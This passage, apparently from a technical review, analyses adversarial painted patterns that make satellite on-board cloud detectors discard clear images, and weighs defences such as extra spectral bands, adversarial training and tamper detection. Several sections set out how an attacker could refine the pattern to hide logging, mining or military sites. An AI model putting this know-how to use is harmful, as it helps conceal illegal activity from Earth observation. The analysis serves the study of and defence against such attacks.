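For the cloud pattern in band 1, this gives 100 × 60 / 2,000 = 3, so each pixel averages a 3 × 3 block of cells. If the cells alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 like a chessboard, each block has either five bright cells and four dark ones or the reverse. The block averages are then 0.53 and 0.47, which reduces the contrast from 0.6 to less than 0.07.

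The simulation kept all 10,000 band 1 values, although a real image would have only about 1,100 independent ones. The replica detector therefore received fine detail in band 1 that its training images could not contain, and networks can react strongly to unfamiliar input. The published results therefore probably overstate how well the attack works. The size of the error depends on the pattern. Averaging removes fine detail but preserves overall brightness, so a pattern of large bright areas would lose little.

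Bands 2 and 8 have 10 m pixels, so they can show the cells. Cells that don't line up with the pixel grid would still blend with their neighbours, though the random rotations in the search probably caused similar blending.

Shrestha and colleagues simulated decals on vehicles, blurring detail that the camera could not resolve and restricting the decals' colours and design. The attack's success rate against one network fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. They changed several restrictions at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to the blurring alone.

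The simulation includes the effect of sunlight in the paints' values but not in the scenes', which could make the attack look either weaker or stronger than it would be in practice. Sunlight at ground level is roughly two thirds as strong in band 8 (near infrared) as in band 2 (blue). A white paint that reflects 80% of both might therefore get simulated values of 0.8 in blue and 0.53 in near infrared. In a real reflectance image, it would have about 0.8 in both, which is closer to the colour of a cloud. An attacker who corrected the calculation might find a stronger pattern. But the original pattern, if painted, would have different colours from those the program had optimised, and it could fail.

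The distortion is much larger in short-wave infrared. Sunlight in band 12 is only about a twentieth as strong as in band 2, so the simulated paints are almost black in band 12, regardless of their actual reflectance. The three-band replica doesn't use band 12, but a detector that uses all 13 bands does.

For CloudScout itself, the calculation should include sunlight. According to *CloudScout*, PhiSat-1's camera produces radiance images, and the team converted its training data to match. Radiance also depends on the Sun's height, so the pattern would have to work at very different levels of brightness.

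The atmosphere also changes the pattern's colours as seen by the satellite. Suppose that in band 1 it adds 0.1 to every value and lets through 80% of the light from the ground. A cell with a reflectance of 0.8 then appears as 0.74, and one with 0.1 appears as 0.18, so the contrast between them falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The change is much smaller in band 8. The simulation pastes the paint values directly into images that already include the atmosphere's effect, so in band 1 its dark cells are too dark and its bright cells too bright.

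Du and colleagues varied the pattern with random noise, scaling and corruption to imitate changes in lighting. But noise that differs from pixel to pixel largely averages out, while haze shifts every pixel in a band in the same direction. Haze reduces the pattern's contrast, which should weaken the attack, but it also makes the rest of the scene brighter in blue and a little more like cloud.

The simulation leaves out several other effects.

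| Effect | What would happen | Likely result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Light from neighbouring ground | Air scatters some of it into the line of sight, so a bright pattern on dark ground looks dimmer and its edges blur | Weaker on dark ground, little change on bright sand |
| Viewing angle | The pattern looks narrower from the side, and glossy paint changes in brightness | Little change from almost overhead, weaker from the side |
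| Slopes | Ground facing the Sun looks brighter, and ground facing away looks darker | Weaker in hills |
| Dust and fading | Dust dulls the blue and moves colours towards those of soil | Weaker over time, but better hidden in a desert |
| Snow | It covers the pattern | The pattern stops working, although the snow itself may look like cloud |

Viewing angle hardly matters for PhiSat-1. In a 2019 talk on *CloudScout*, Marco Esposito of the company cosine gave the camera's field of view as 31 degrees. If the camera points straight down, everything it sees is within about 15.5 degrees of the vertical, and at that angle a flat pattern looks only 4% narrower. Slopes matter more, and Du and colleagues chose hills as one of their two hiding places. With the Sun 45 degrees from the vertical, a 20-degree slope facing away from it looks 40% darker than flat ground, and one facing towards it looks 28%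 brighter.

Most of these effects would weaken the published pattern, but a new search that included them might recover part of the loss. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) had already suggested one way to do this. They optimised a single patch over several satellite images of the same place, taken on different dates, and used each image's recorded pixel size to scale the patch correctly. Half of the places in their data had three images or fewer. Sentinel-2 passes over most sites about every five days, so it could provide a longer series that shows how the surroundings change with the seasons. The series wouldn't show how haze or dust would affect the pattern, so the attacker would have to model that separately.

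### How have patches done in real photographs?

Du, Chen and colleagues, who designed the cloud pattern, had some success with a physical attack on a car detector. In the study already mentioned, they printed patches on coated paper and tested them with three cars. They filmed one site from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and another from a drone at 60 m. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the car's roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 m long, on the ground around the car.

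The patches lowered the detector's average score for a car by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the design and the light. (The accompanying text gives the upper figure as 85%.) In the street, roof patches lowered the score by an average of 73%, about the same as the 71% in the digital test. In the car park, the drop averaged 51% in the drone footage, compared with 88% in the digital test.

That 51% is hard to interpret, because patches of random colours also lowered the scores by 51% in the digital car park test. The two averages are calculated slightly differently, but the match means much of the drop could have come from covering the roof with something unusual. The team did not film random patches, which would have shown whether it did.

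The digital tests also ranked the designs wrongly. In simulation, the strips around the car beat the roof patch, but in the street the roof patch did better on both cars where the two can be compared. On the white car in sunlight, the roof patch lowered the score by 72% and the strips by 25%. If a simulated ranking can be wrong at 40 m, the ranking of the cloud patterns may not hold when they are viewed through the atmosphere either. More elaborate simulation did not help, as patches that the team optimised with artificial rain, snow and fog did worse than patches optimised without them, even in tests with artificial weather.

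Shrestha and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2026. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what colours their printer could produce, then optimised decals using only those colours. Limiting the colours raised the attack's success rate on three of the six networks of one type and lowered it on some others.

The physical test used two die-cast model vehicles and scaled down the camera distance to match, so each photograph matched the view of a real vehicle from tens of metres up. In the 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal.

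With no successes in 21 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% at the 95% confidence level, which is above the 12.1% predicted by the simulation. At the predicted rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the photographs came from only seven camera positions. Shrestha and colleagues therefore conclude only that they did not detect an effect. They also cite earlier studies by Hartnett and colleagues and by Woo and Lee, which found physical attacks on overhead images harder than digital results had suggested.

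Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFD*, got a better result under easier conditions. They put small squares of coloured paper on four metal model aircraft and photographed them with a fixed camera at a fixed angle. The detector missed all four aircraft, despite small errors in the squares' colour and position. But the researchers had optimised each set of squares for its target, and they warn that changes in viewpoint, scale or camera position can spoil the effect. An attacker targeting a satellite would need one pattern that worked over many passes.

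None of these tests involved a cloud detector, near infrared or a satellite. There is even less field evidence for attacks that work across visible and invisible bands. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) designed patches for detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. They chose from a library of industrial materials, since a dark-coated metal can look like a dark ceramic but give off much less heat radiation. Their best patches hid vehicles in 64% to 86% of cases, but only in simulation. The study supports the idea that an attacker can choose how a patch looks in visible light separately from how it looks in an invisible band. It doesn't cover near infrared, where a patch's appearance depends on the sunlight it reflects rather than the heat it gives off.

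In one respect, the cloud pattern would be easier to use than a decal on a car. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal's success rate against one network fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 m to under 4% at 50 to 63 m, because the decal shrank in the image. A satellite's height barely changes, so the cloud pattern would fill about the same number of pixels on every pass. However, because the satellite is so high, the pattern would have to be enormous.

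### What would the attacker have to know?

The simulated attacker had the replica's exact weights. A real attacker would probably have only CloudScout's published design, and the weights in orbit may change. The chip that ESA chose accepts a new network during the mission, and the *CloudScout* team planned to improve accuracy using images from PhiSat-1's own camera. After such an update, an attacker who had reconstructed the launch version from Sentinel-2 images would have an outdated copy.

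Attacks sometimes carry over from one network to another. Huang and colleagues took patches optimised for each of five detectors and tested them on all five. The average success rate was 74% on the intended detector and 54% on the others. The conditions favoured carry-over, since all five detectors had the same task and four belonged to one family of designs.

Shrestha and colleagues got less regular results. They optimised decals partly against a small network, SegFormer-B0, on which the success rate averaged 15%. On SegFormer-B2, a larger version of the same design, it was below 2%. On DeepLabv3, whose design is quite different, it was 78%, though an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for 17 of those points. A network's design is therefore a poor guide to whether a pattern will work on it. An attacker could train several replicas and search for one pattern that works on them all,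 but would still not know how the real network would respond.

An even larger unknown is whether the pattern would work on a network that makes masks, which PhiSat-1 probably used to filter its images. Shrestha and colleagues tested how far a decal's influence reaches in such networks. A decal optimised for a single image, without limits on its colours, removed 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the area it covered. A decal that had to work on many images removed only 6.5%. The cloud pattern also has to work on many images, so if a mask-making cloud detector behaves the same way, the pattern would turn little more than its own 4% of the image "cloudy", far short of the 70% threshold.

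Some attackers use only the network's outputs, not its weights. Guo and colleagues' program tried sets of coloured squares, kept the ones that lowered the detector's scores, and repeated this for up to 100 rounds with several candidates in each. This is easy when the attacker can run the detector on a computer, but with a satellite, every trial requires repainting the ground and waiting for the next pass. If the satellite passes every 15 days, the average for Φsat-2, 100 trials take more than four years, and cloudy days yield no information.

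The attacker would not see the detector's score. At best, they would see that an image was missing from the archive, which could also mean that the operator had not taken one or had kept it private. The attacker could compare the gaps with clear days in Sentinel-2's public images, but would need many satellite passes to tell a working pattern from coincidence.

### Who would gain from it?

The attack's main attraction is that it hides more ground than the pattern covers. A 100 by 100 pixel pattern fills 1/26 of the image, so a successful attack hides 26 times the pattern's area. With the simulated 20 m pixels, 4 km² of paint would hide about 105 km². Covering that much land with nets or sheeting would be far more work, so the pattern would make most sense for activity spread over a wide area, such as logging, mining or military exercises. A roof or a net is a cheaper way to hide one building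 or a few vehicles, and it works against every optical camera, whatever software processes the images. Mobile activity can also pause when a satellite is due, since orbits are predictable.

The pattern would protect a site only from satellites whose detector it fools and which then discard the image. Sentinel-2 sends full scenes to the ground, so it would record both the site and a conspicuous square several hundred pixels across at its finest resolution. Camouflage might hide the square in an ordinary colour image, but not necessarily from an analyst who displays the near-infrared band. Construction would be visible for weeks or months before the pattern was complete.

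Radar satellites would also image the site. They send out microwaves, which pass through cloud, and record the echo, which depends on shape, roughness and moisture rather than the colour of paint. Czaja and colleagues note that Sentinel-1, a European radar mission, images the entire Earth over a period of days. Radar images show less of some things, such as the colour of crops or polluted water, so the pattern might still help an attacker hide those.

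For most other purposes, the attack could at best delay detection. Suppose a company's satellites photograph a forest every day and filter their images on board, while the next usable public image is five days away. A pattern that defeated the filter would hide illegal logging until then. But the loggers would have to lay out several square kilometres of coloured sheeting next to the site, which could itself draw attention.

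## Which defences were tested on the cloud detector?

Du and colleagues tested three changes to the replica detector: giving it all 13 bands instead of three, widening its layers, and adding two layers. Only the extra bands gave strong protection. Against a pattern of paint mixtures, the 13-band detector wrongly rejected 4 of every 100 clear scenes, while the original rejected 81. However, the simulation makes paint look unrealistically dark in short-wave infrared, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Nobody has tested the 13-band detector against a pattern with unrestricted colours.

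### Three modified detectors

Du and colleagues used one 100 by 100 pixel pattern in each test. They searched for the pattern with the paint term but without camouflage, so the comparable result for the original detector is its accuracy of 0.19.

| Detector | Clear-scene accuracy with the pattern | Mean cloud confidence without the pattern | Mean cloud confidence with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
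| Original, three bands | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 13 bands | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Layers √2 times wider | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Two more convolutional layers | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The wider and the deeper network each have about twice as many weights as the original. The wider network's layers are √2 times as wide because the number of weights in a layer is proportional to its inputs times its outputs, so making both √2 times larger doubles the total. For example, a layer of 3 by 3 filters with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 589,824 weights, and one with 362 of each has about 1.18 million.

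Extra bands add far fewer weights. Each band adds about 3,200 to the first layer, so ten add about 32,000, or 2.5% of the network, if nothing else changes. The most effective defence therefore added the fewest weights, and a larger network does not in itself give much protection.

Widening or deepening the network may not have helped. Each result comes from one trained network and apparently one search, so a retrained copy of the original might also have scored 0.25 or 0.38. The scores of the three detectors that read three bands give a rough idea of how much such results vary, and 0.96 is far outside their range.

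The replica of CloudScout seems to have four convolutional layers, whereas the original may have ten. The attack worked almost as well on a deeper version with six, so the attack's success doesn't seem to depend on the replica being so shallow.

The pattern also raised the 13-band detector's mean cloud confidence from 0.06 to 0.14, but it rarely changed the label to "cloudy". The 4% of scenes that the detector rejected don't account for the whole rise, because even if it had given each of them a confidence of 1, the others would have averaged about 0.10.

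### Why each detector needed a new pattern

Du and colleagues optimised a new pattern against each modified detector. This is a fairer test than reusing the old pattern, because an attacker who learned of the change could also optimise a new one. High accuracy against the old pattern might have shown only that the pattern was tuned to another network's weights. Retraining the original detector without any defence might also have produced high accuracy against it.

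In *On the Defense Against Adversarial Examples Beyond the Visible Spectrum* (2018), Ortiz, Fuentes and colleagues described a check on two short-wave infrared bands that recognised altered images with 83% to 100% accuracy. They assumed that the attacker did not know about the check and did not try to evade it, which made the attack easier to defend against.

Even with a new search, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. The accuracy of 0.19 proves that a strong pattern exists for the original detector. One may also exist for the 13-band version, where accuracy was 0.96, because the search could have missed it. Du and colleagues do not report repeating the search or adjusting its settings for that version.

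The paint term probably wasn't the obstacle. Raising the cloud probability from 0.14 to 0.5 would lower the detector term by about 1.27. With the paint term weighted at 5.0, that would outweigh moving every pixel 0.25 further from the nearest paint. The search would have accepted that exchange, so either no mixture of the 80 paints made it possible or the search failed to find one that did.

### Why might more bands help?

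Du and colleagues suggest that the attack became weaker because the pattern had to bias all 13 bands at once. That explanation works only if the attacker cannot choose the value in each band separately.

An attacker who edits the image data can choose the values in each band separately, so more bands may make the attack easier. The toy attack near the start raised a three-band detector's score by about 7.9. With 13 bands, the same small change to every input raises the score by about 34 if the weights are of similar size. Ortiz and colleagues likewise consider networks that read invisible bands "even easier" to fool because an attacker can modify more information.

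An attacker using paint cannot set a pixel's value in each band separately, because the paint mixture determines its value in every band. Ten extra bands therefore give the detector more information without giving the attacker any new choices. A mixture that looks like cloud in bands 1, 2 and 8 may look quite different from cloud in the others.

The physics of light suggests that a pattern can pass for thick low cloud in band 10, but not for high cirrus, because water vapour hides the ground in that band. Du and colleagues did not test this explanation.

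Band 9 should be more useful against a pattern that imitates low cloud. Water vapour absorbs some of the light in this band. Light reflected by the ground crosses the whole layer of vapour twice, while light reflected by a cloud crosses only the vapour above it. Suppose that 40% of the light remains after travelling to the ground and back, and 80% after travelling to the cloud top and back. If paint and cloud both reflect 80% of the light, the paint appears as 0.32 in band 9 and the cloud as 0.64. In the neighbouring band 8A, where vapour absorbs little, both appear as about 0.8. To match the cloud's ratio between the two bands, a paint would have to reflect twice as much light at 945 nm as at 865 nm, which is hard to achieve with ordinary pigments.

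Detectors can make good use of such bands when they are not under attack. *Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) cites an earlier detector that used bands related to water vapour and reached 97% to 100% accuracy on images from a satellite and an airborne sensor.

### How the simulated paint favours the defence

The simulation probably makes the defence look better than it is. The mismatch in sunlight between paints and scenes, described earlier, makes the simulated paints much too dark in short-wave infrared (bands 11 and 12). With the strength of sunlight in band 2 set to 1, a white paint that reflects 60% in bands 11 and 12 gets simulated values of only 0.10 and 0.03.

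The simulated paint is then bright in visible light and almost black in short-wave infrared, which is roughly the spectrum of snow. A detector that had learned to tell snow from cloud would be likely to label the pattern clear. Real white paint would be much brighter in short-wave infrared, so more like cloud. Some of the improvement from 0.19 to 0.96 may disappear in a corrected simulation.

In band 10, the same mistake happens to give a realistic result, because the simulated paint is almost black, as real paint would normally look from orbit. In band 9, the calculation includes absorption on the way down but not on the way back up, so it may understate the difference between paint and cloud.

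Two further tests would show where the protection comes from. One is to optimise a pattern with unrestricted colours against the 13-band detector. Du and colleagues did this for the original detector and lowered its accuracy to 0.03. If such a pattern also defeated the 13-band detector, the protection would come from the limits of paint, which would not constrain an attacker who could edit the image data. The other test is to remove bands one at a time and repeat the attack. Du and colleagues tested detectors with three and 13 bands but none in between, so it is unclear whether the number of bands matters or only a few particular ones.

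They also tested only one pattern size. Splitting the pattern into smaller patches had greatly weakened the attack on the original detector, so a larger pattern might work better on the 13-band version. A square of 200 by 200 pixels would cover only 15% of the image, but at 20 m per pixel it would measure 16 km² on the ground. They did not try adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, or combine the extra bands with a larger network.

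### Do extra bands protect other networks?

Extra bands have not been a reliable defence against attackers who can change every band. Networks that classify hyperspectral images, which often have more than a hundred narrow bands, remain vulnerable to digital attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) reports that its attack stayed effective after the defender averaged neighbouring bands or added random noise. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) finds that adversarial training makes such networks more resistant to strong white-box attacks, which implies that the many bands alone had not protected them enough. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) reports a similar weakness in networks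 that classify medical images.

Near infrared did not help against data poisoning either, where the attacker alters the training images instead of the scene. In *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) added a black line to 10% of the training images and labelled the foliage in them as buildings. When the line appeared in a new image, the network that used only red, green and blue labelled 92.4% of the foliage pixels as buildings. Two networks that also used near infrared mislabelled 93.2% and 93.7% of them in the same way.

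Extra information is a more promising defence when the attacker can't manipulate all of it. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) tested a system for ships that combines several sensors. A patch designed to fool only the optical detector had almost no effect on the combined system's confidence. An attacker whose paint can imitate a cloud in some bands but not others faces a similar limit.

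But an attacker can still fool a network while leaving one of its input channels untouched. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023) reports that networks using both colour and depth are highly vulnerable even when the attacker changes only the colours, although researchers had expected them to be more robust than networks using colour alone. A network combines its inputs, so it can reach the wrong answer even when some of them don't support it. Du and colleagues' explanation, that an attacker has to bias all the bands, therefore needs evidence that their detector relies on the bands that paint cannot imitate.

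There is a simple way to measure this. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, replaced the near-infrared layer of each test image with the layer from another image and recorded the loss of accuracy:

reliance on a band = (normal accuracy − accuracy with that band shuffled) / normal accuracy

A network whose accuracy fell from 92% to 69% after shuffling would score 0.25. The team compared aircraft classifiers that stacked all bands at the input with others that processed near infrared separately and combined the results later. The two designs were about equally accurate, but the second relied more on near infrared. When the task was labelling individual pixels, the second design relied on near infrared less than the first, though the team trained only one network of each kind for that task.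 Nobody has published such scores for the 13-band cloud detector.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the aircraft classifiers on images with noise, blur and simulated bad weather. When these affected every band, adding near infrared to the visible bands made little difference to the loss of accuracy. These disturbances were random, so the results don't show how a network would respond to an optimised pattern.

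An older study by Kalin, Noever and colleagues, *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), is only indirectly relevant because it tested a vehicle classifier. They trained separate copies of the classifier on infrared, grey, red, green, blue and ordinary colour images. The infrared copy withstood two of six attack types when they were designed for another channel, and the researchers left defences against the other four to future work. The results show that some attacks don't carry over from one channel to another, but they are little evidence about a network that uses several channels together. The infrared copy was also the least accurate without an attack, at 73.6%, compared with 79.8% for the green one.

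Ortiz and colleagues instead let a network learn which bands to use when labelling pixels in 16-band satellite images. This selection, combined with adversarial training, made the network more robust to digital attacks. Choosing bands that are hard to manipulate may therefore matter more than adding as many as possible.

### What would the defence cost in ordinary images?

Du and colleagues state that the larger detectors had "slightly worse cloud detection accuracy" but give no figures for this. Without an adversarial pattern, all the detectors labelled practically every clear scene correctly. The only visible sign of worse performance is that mean cloud confidence on those scenes rose from 0.05 to between 0.06 and 0.08. The remark may refer to that rise or to an unpublished test that included cloudy scenes.

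Even a small loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit for the mission as a whole. In the earlier example of 1,000 captures, an attacked site appeared in about three clear images. Based on these results, the original detector would lose an average of 2.4 of them, and the 13-band version would lose 0.1. If the extra bands caused more than about two additional false positives per 1,000 captures elsewhere, the satellite would lose more clear images than the defence saved. A user who needs the attacked site might still prefer the 13-band detector, because it saves the images the attacker wants to suppress.

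### Can a satellite afford more bands?

A 13-band version needs modestly more computation than the original network, about 40 billion multiplications per image compared with about 32 billion, assuming the four layers worked out earlier, each followed by 2 by 2 pooling. Widening the layers by a factor of √2 would nearly double the computation. With 32-bit weights, the 13-band network would take up about 5.05 MB, slightly over the 5 MB limit in *CloudScout*, but 16-bit weights would halve its size.

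CloudScout's board accepted only three bands because of its conversion software, but newer hardware has removed that restriction. *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) describes a 12-band detector that gives each image one label and runs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The detector reached 98.4% accuracy with 0.9% false positives and took 17.5 milliseconds per tile of 256 by 256 pixels, at about 2.5 watts. Images of CloudScout's size, 512 by 512 pixels, did not fit into the board's memory. Four tiles cover the same area and would take 70 milliseconds and about 0.18 joules, compared with CloudScout's 325 milliseconds and 0.6 joules.

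A 100 by 100 pixel pattern that lies entirely within one of these smaller tiles would fill 15% of it, which might make that tile easier to misclassify. But the wrong label would affect only a quarter of the original image.

Extra bands also slightly slow down detectors that produce masks. On a small processor, the first stage of *Fast-SEnSeI*, which converts any set of bands into a fixed format, takes 30 milliseconds for five bands and 91 for ten. The second stage, which produces the mask, takes 324 milliseconds either way, so doubling the number of bands adds about 17% to the total time.

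Without an attack, these bands improve accuracy only slightly. On Sentinel-2 images, going from four bands to ten raised the average overlap between *Fast-SEnSeI*'s masks and the reference masks from 65.0% to 66.2%. The main reason to add them would therefore have to be resistance to attacks.

The camera is a greater obstacle than the processor. Φsat-2's seven-band camera, for example, does not record short-wave infrared. In *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026), Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues consider this one reason their program found under 3% of the oil-affected image patches in simulated tests. In *Transferability and Generalization Investigation of Multiclass Cloud Masking Networks for unseen Biomes* (2026), Greza, You and Jutzi point out that most Earth observation missions with visible and near-infrared sensors lack the short-wave infrared that Sentinel-2's own cloud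 detector uses.

Such missions cannot adopt the 13-band defence by changing their software. They could use all the bands they have, but nobody has tested whether seven or ten bands would stop the pattern. White paint and cloud look similar throughout visible light and much of the near infrared, so the benefit would probably be smaller than with 13 bands unless the camera recorded a band that water vapour absorbs.

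Even if the camera records suitable bands, the network must be trained to use them. Greza and colleagues gave a short-wave infrared band to a network that had not been trained on it, and its cloud masks hardly changed. Differences in calibration can also cause errors. Szywala and colleagues trained their program on simulated reflectance images, but the first images from Φsat-2 contained values that the satellite team had not converted to reflectance. The program flagged large areas of normal sea as anomalies, and the researchers had to retrain it on real images. A cloud detector that compares 13 bands could fail in a similar way, and after retraining it, the operator would have to test it against a new pattern.

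## Which defences from other satellite tasks could protect a cloud detector?

No published study appears to have tested a defence from another satellite task against the cloud pattern, so each can be judged only by how it works and how it performed elsewhere. The most suitable defences limit how much one part of an image can affect the label, or give people on the ground enough information to catch a wrong label. Many of the others target faint noise spread over a whole image. Mei and colleagues point out that such noise has no effect in the physical world because cameras cannot pick it up, so an attacker would have to add it to the image data. A painted pattern covers only 4% of the image, but its colours can be as strong as paint allows.

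### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the designer attacks the network while training it and uses the attacked images, with their correct labels, as training examples. Sun and colleagues call this the most effective and most widely used defence. It combines two searches:

minimise over the weights: average over the training images of (maximum over the allowed changes of the loss)

The inner search looks for the change to an image that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer search adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. If a pattern raises the cloud probability of a clear scene from 0.05 to 0.9, the loss under CloudScout's doubled penalty for false positives rises from 0.1 to 4.6, so the attacked scene affects the weights much more than the original did.

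The changes the designer allows during training largely determine what the network learns to resist. For faint noise, the designer might let each value change by at most 0.02. For the cloud pattern, the designer would allow any mixture of paints within one square, anywhere in the image. Training on faint noise does little to make a network resist a painted square.

Under the 70% threshold, a small bright area should never make a cloudless scene "cloudy", so training on patterns would push the network towards judging how much of the image is cloudy, which it should do anyway. But the network might only learn to recognise square outlines, and an attacker could then use another shape. The training patterns would therefore need to vary in shape and size.

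All the extra computation happens on the ground, during training. If the inner search takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation, which is feasible for a network as small as the replica detector. The finished network is no larger and runs no slower in orbit.

The evidence for adversarial training on satellite images is encouraging but limited. Early tests on networks that classify satellite scenes found much better resistance, but only against a simple one-step attack. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* that, for networks that label individual pixels, adversarial training works better when the attack also exploits relationships between different parts of an image.

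Earlier researchers had reported that adversarial training made segmentation networks fairly robust. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) tested such networks against a wider set of attacks and found that they clearly lacked robustness. A cloud detector trained against patterns from one search method would likewise need testing against patterns from others. None of these studies measured protection against a large patch in satellite images.

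### Cleaning the image first

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and tries to remove the attack from the image before the network processes it. Sun and colleagues built a second network, DefenseNet, to do this. They designed it together with the haze attack on object detection mentioned near the start.

The attack computes each pixel as follows:

hazy pixel = original pixel × exposure × (1 − cloud) + cloud

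A pixel with a value of 0.4, an exposure of 1 and a cloud value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 1 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.3 = 0.58. The attacker may change the exposure by up to 0.06 and the cloud value by up to 0.03. Raising both to the limit gives 0.4 × 1.06 × (1 − 0.33) + 0.33, or about 0.61. The attack takes ten small steps in the direction that most increases the object detector's errors, while another network penalises haze that looks unnatural.

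DefenseNet learns to turn the hazy images into the clear originals. The researchers also trained it on versions with random noise added to the exposure and cloud values, to prepare it for unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the object detector's F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects or marks things that are not objects. The detector scored 0.905 on clear images without an attack.

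| Images | Without DefenseNet | With DefenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synthetic cloud | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| Adversarial haze | 0.257 | 0.823 |
| Unfamiliar noise attack, best result | 0.138 | 0.724 |
| Unfamiliar noise attack, worst result | 0.133 | 0.327 |

DefenseNet almost completely undoes the attack it was trained on, but its success against five other attacks varies widely. It also makes results slightly worse on ordinary cloudy images. A version built on an existing haze-removal network avoids this drawback and scores between 0.53 and 0.78 on the attacks it wasn't trained on.

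These results probably overstate the protection, because the attacker targeted only the object detector. An attacker who knew about DefenseNet could use gradients through both networks to find haze that survives the cleaning. Du and colleagues tested their own defences more rigorously by optimising a new pattern against each modified cloud detector.

DefenseNet has a more basic problem for a cloud detector, because it removes clouds. An overcast image might come out looking clear, and the satellite would then send it. A suitable version would have to remove painted patterns but leave real clouds alone, which requires telling them apart, the same task the cloud detector fails at. It would also have to guess what the ground under the paint looked like, since paint covers the ground completely, whereas a haze attack lets some of it show through. Sun and colleagues give no running time or power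 use for DefenseNet, which would have to process every image before the detector does.

Simpler cleaning methods need no second network. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total-variation smoothing, in the form that researchers usually test, drops random pixels and rebuilds the image with as few abrupt changes as possible. Both work best against fine noise.

Recent attacks that imitate clouds and fog remain partly effective after JPEG compression or smoothing. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, optimised computer-generated fog to make networks misclassify satellite scenes. On one network, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 30%. On another, smoothing cut it from 96% to 68%, while the success rates of two ordinary noise attacks fell to 23% and 24%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the difference to fog's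 coarse structure, which smoothing leaves largely intact.

*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* reports better results for the defender. Smoothing was effective against its computed clouds, which fooled undefended networks in 91% to 95% of cases on average. The studies may disagree because they weighted smoothness differently, at 0.5 in the 2024 study and 0.03 in the 2026 study. Neither study reports how the cleaning affected accuracy on ordinary images.

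A painted pattern combines large shapes with detail as small as one pixel. Smoothing the image might weaken the published pattern, because the search that produced it did not penalise fine detail. But an attacker could include the smoothing in a new search and find a coarser pattern. Smoothing could also erase texture that the detector needs to tell clouds from snow.

### Detecting an attack on board

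A satellite could also check an image for signs of tampering without changing it. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, tested this at the German Aerospace Center with a network that marks ships in satellite images. For each kind of attack, they trained a separate program to distinguish 10,000 altered images from 10,000 clean ones. They used 70% of the images for training and the rest for testing.

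The comparison covered three sources of information. The first was image features, including brightness, texture, the amount of fine detail and the error caused by compressing the image again. The second was the network's behaviour, such as its average output and running time. The third was the computer's temperature, power draw and memory use.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

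| Source of information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image features | 1.00 for every attack |
| The network's behaviour | 0.52 to 0.89 |
| Hardware readings | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The hardware readings were useless, perhaps because the monitoring tool measured the whole computer, including background tasks. Bouhlal and Brust cite another study that detected up to 99% of attacks by counting cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Hardware readings may therefore be useful if the measurements are finer.

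The perfect result for image features came from a relatively easy test. Most of the alterations were crude, such as blurring the whole image or inverting its brightness, and each program was trained on examples of the attack it had to detect. None of the attacks was a patch or was designed to avoid detection. A pattern covering 4% of an image would also have less effect on statistics for the whole image, so a satellite would need to compute them separately for small regions. It could then look for straight edges or for colour changes between neighbouring pixels that are too abrupt for a cloud.

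False alarms could also outnumber real attacks if attacks were rare. The programs that used image features wrongly flagged between 0% and 0.6% of clean images. In the earlier example of 1,000 captures, that means up to six false alarms, compared with about three clear images of the attacked site. This would be tolerable if an alarm only made the satellite keep an image it would otherwise delete.

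The test computer, a Jetson AGX Orin, has power settings from 15 to 50 watts, while CloudScout's board used 1.8 watts. But the image features take little computation to calculate. A fast Fourier transform, the standard way to measure fine detail, takes about 24 million operations for one 512 by 512 band, less than a thousandth of the number the replica uses to label an image.

### Would a pixel-level mask contain the damage?

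If a detector labels each pixel and mislabels only those under the pattern, the pattern's small area limits the damage. The pattern could then push a scene over the 70% threshold for rejection only if the detector already marked more than 66% of the scene as cloud. To get a cloudless scene rejected, the pattern would also have to make the detector mislabel 173,500 pixels outside it, or 69% of the rest of the image.

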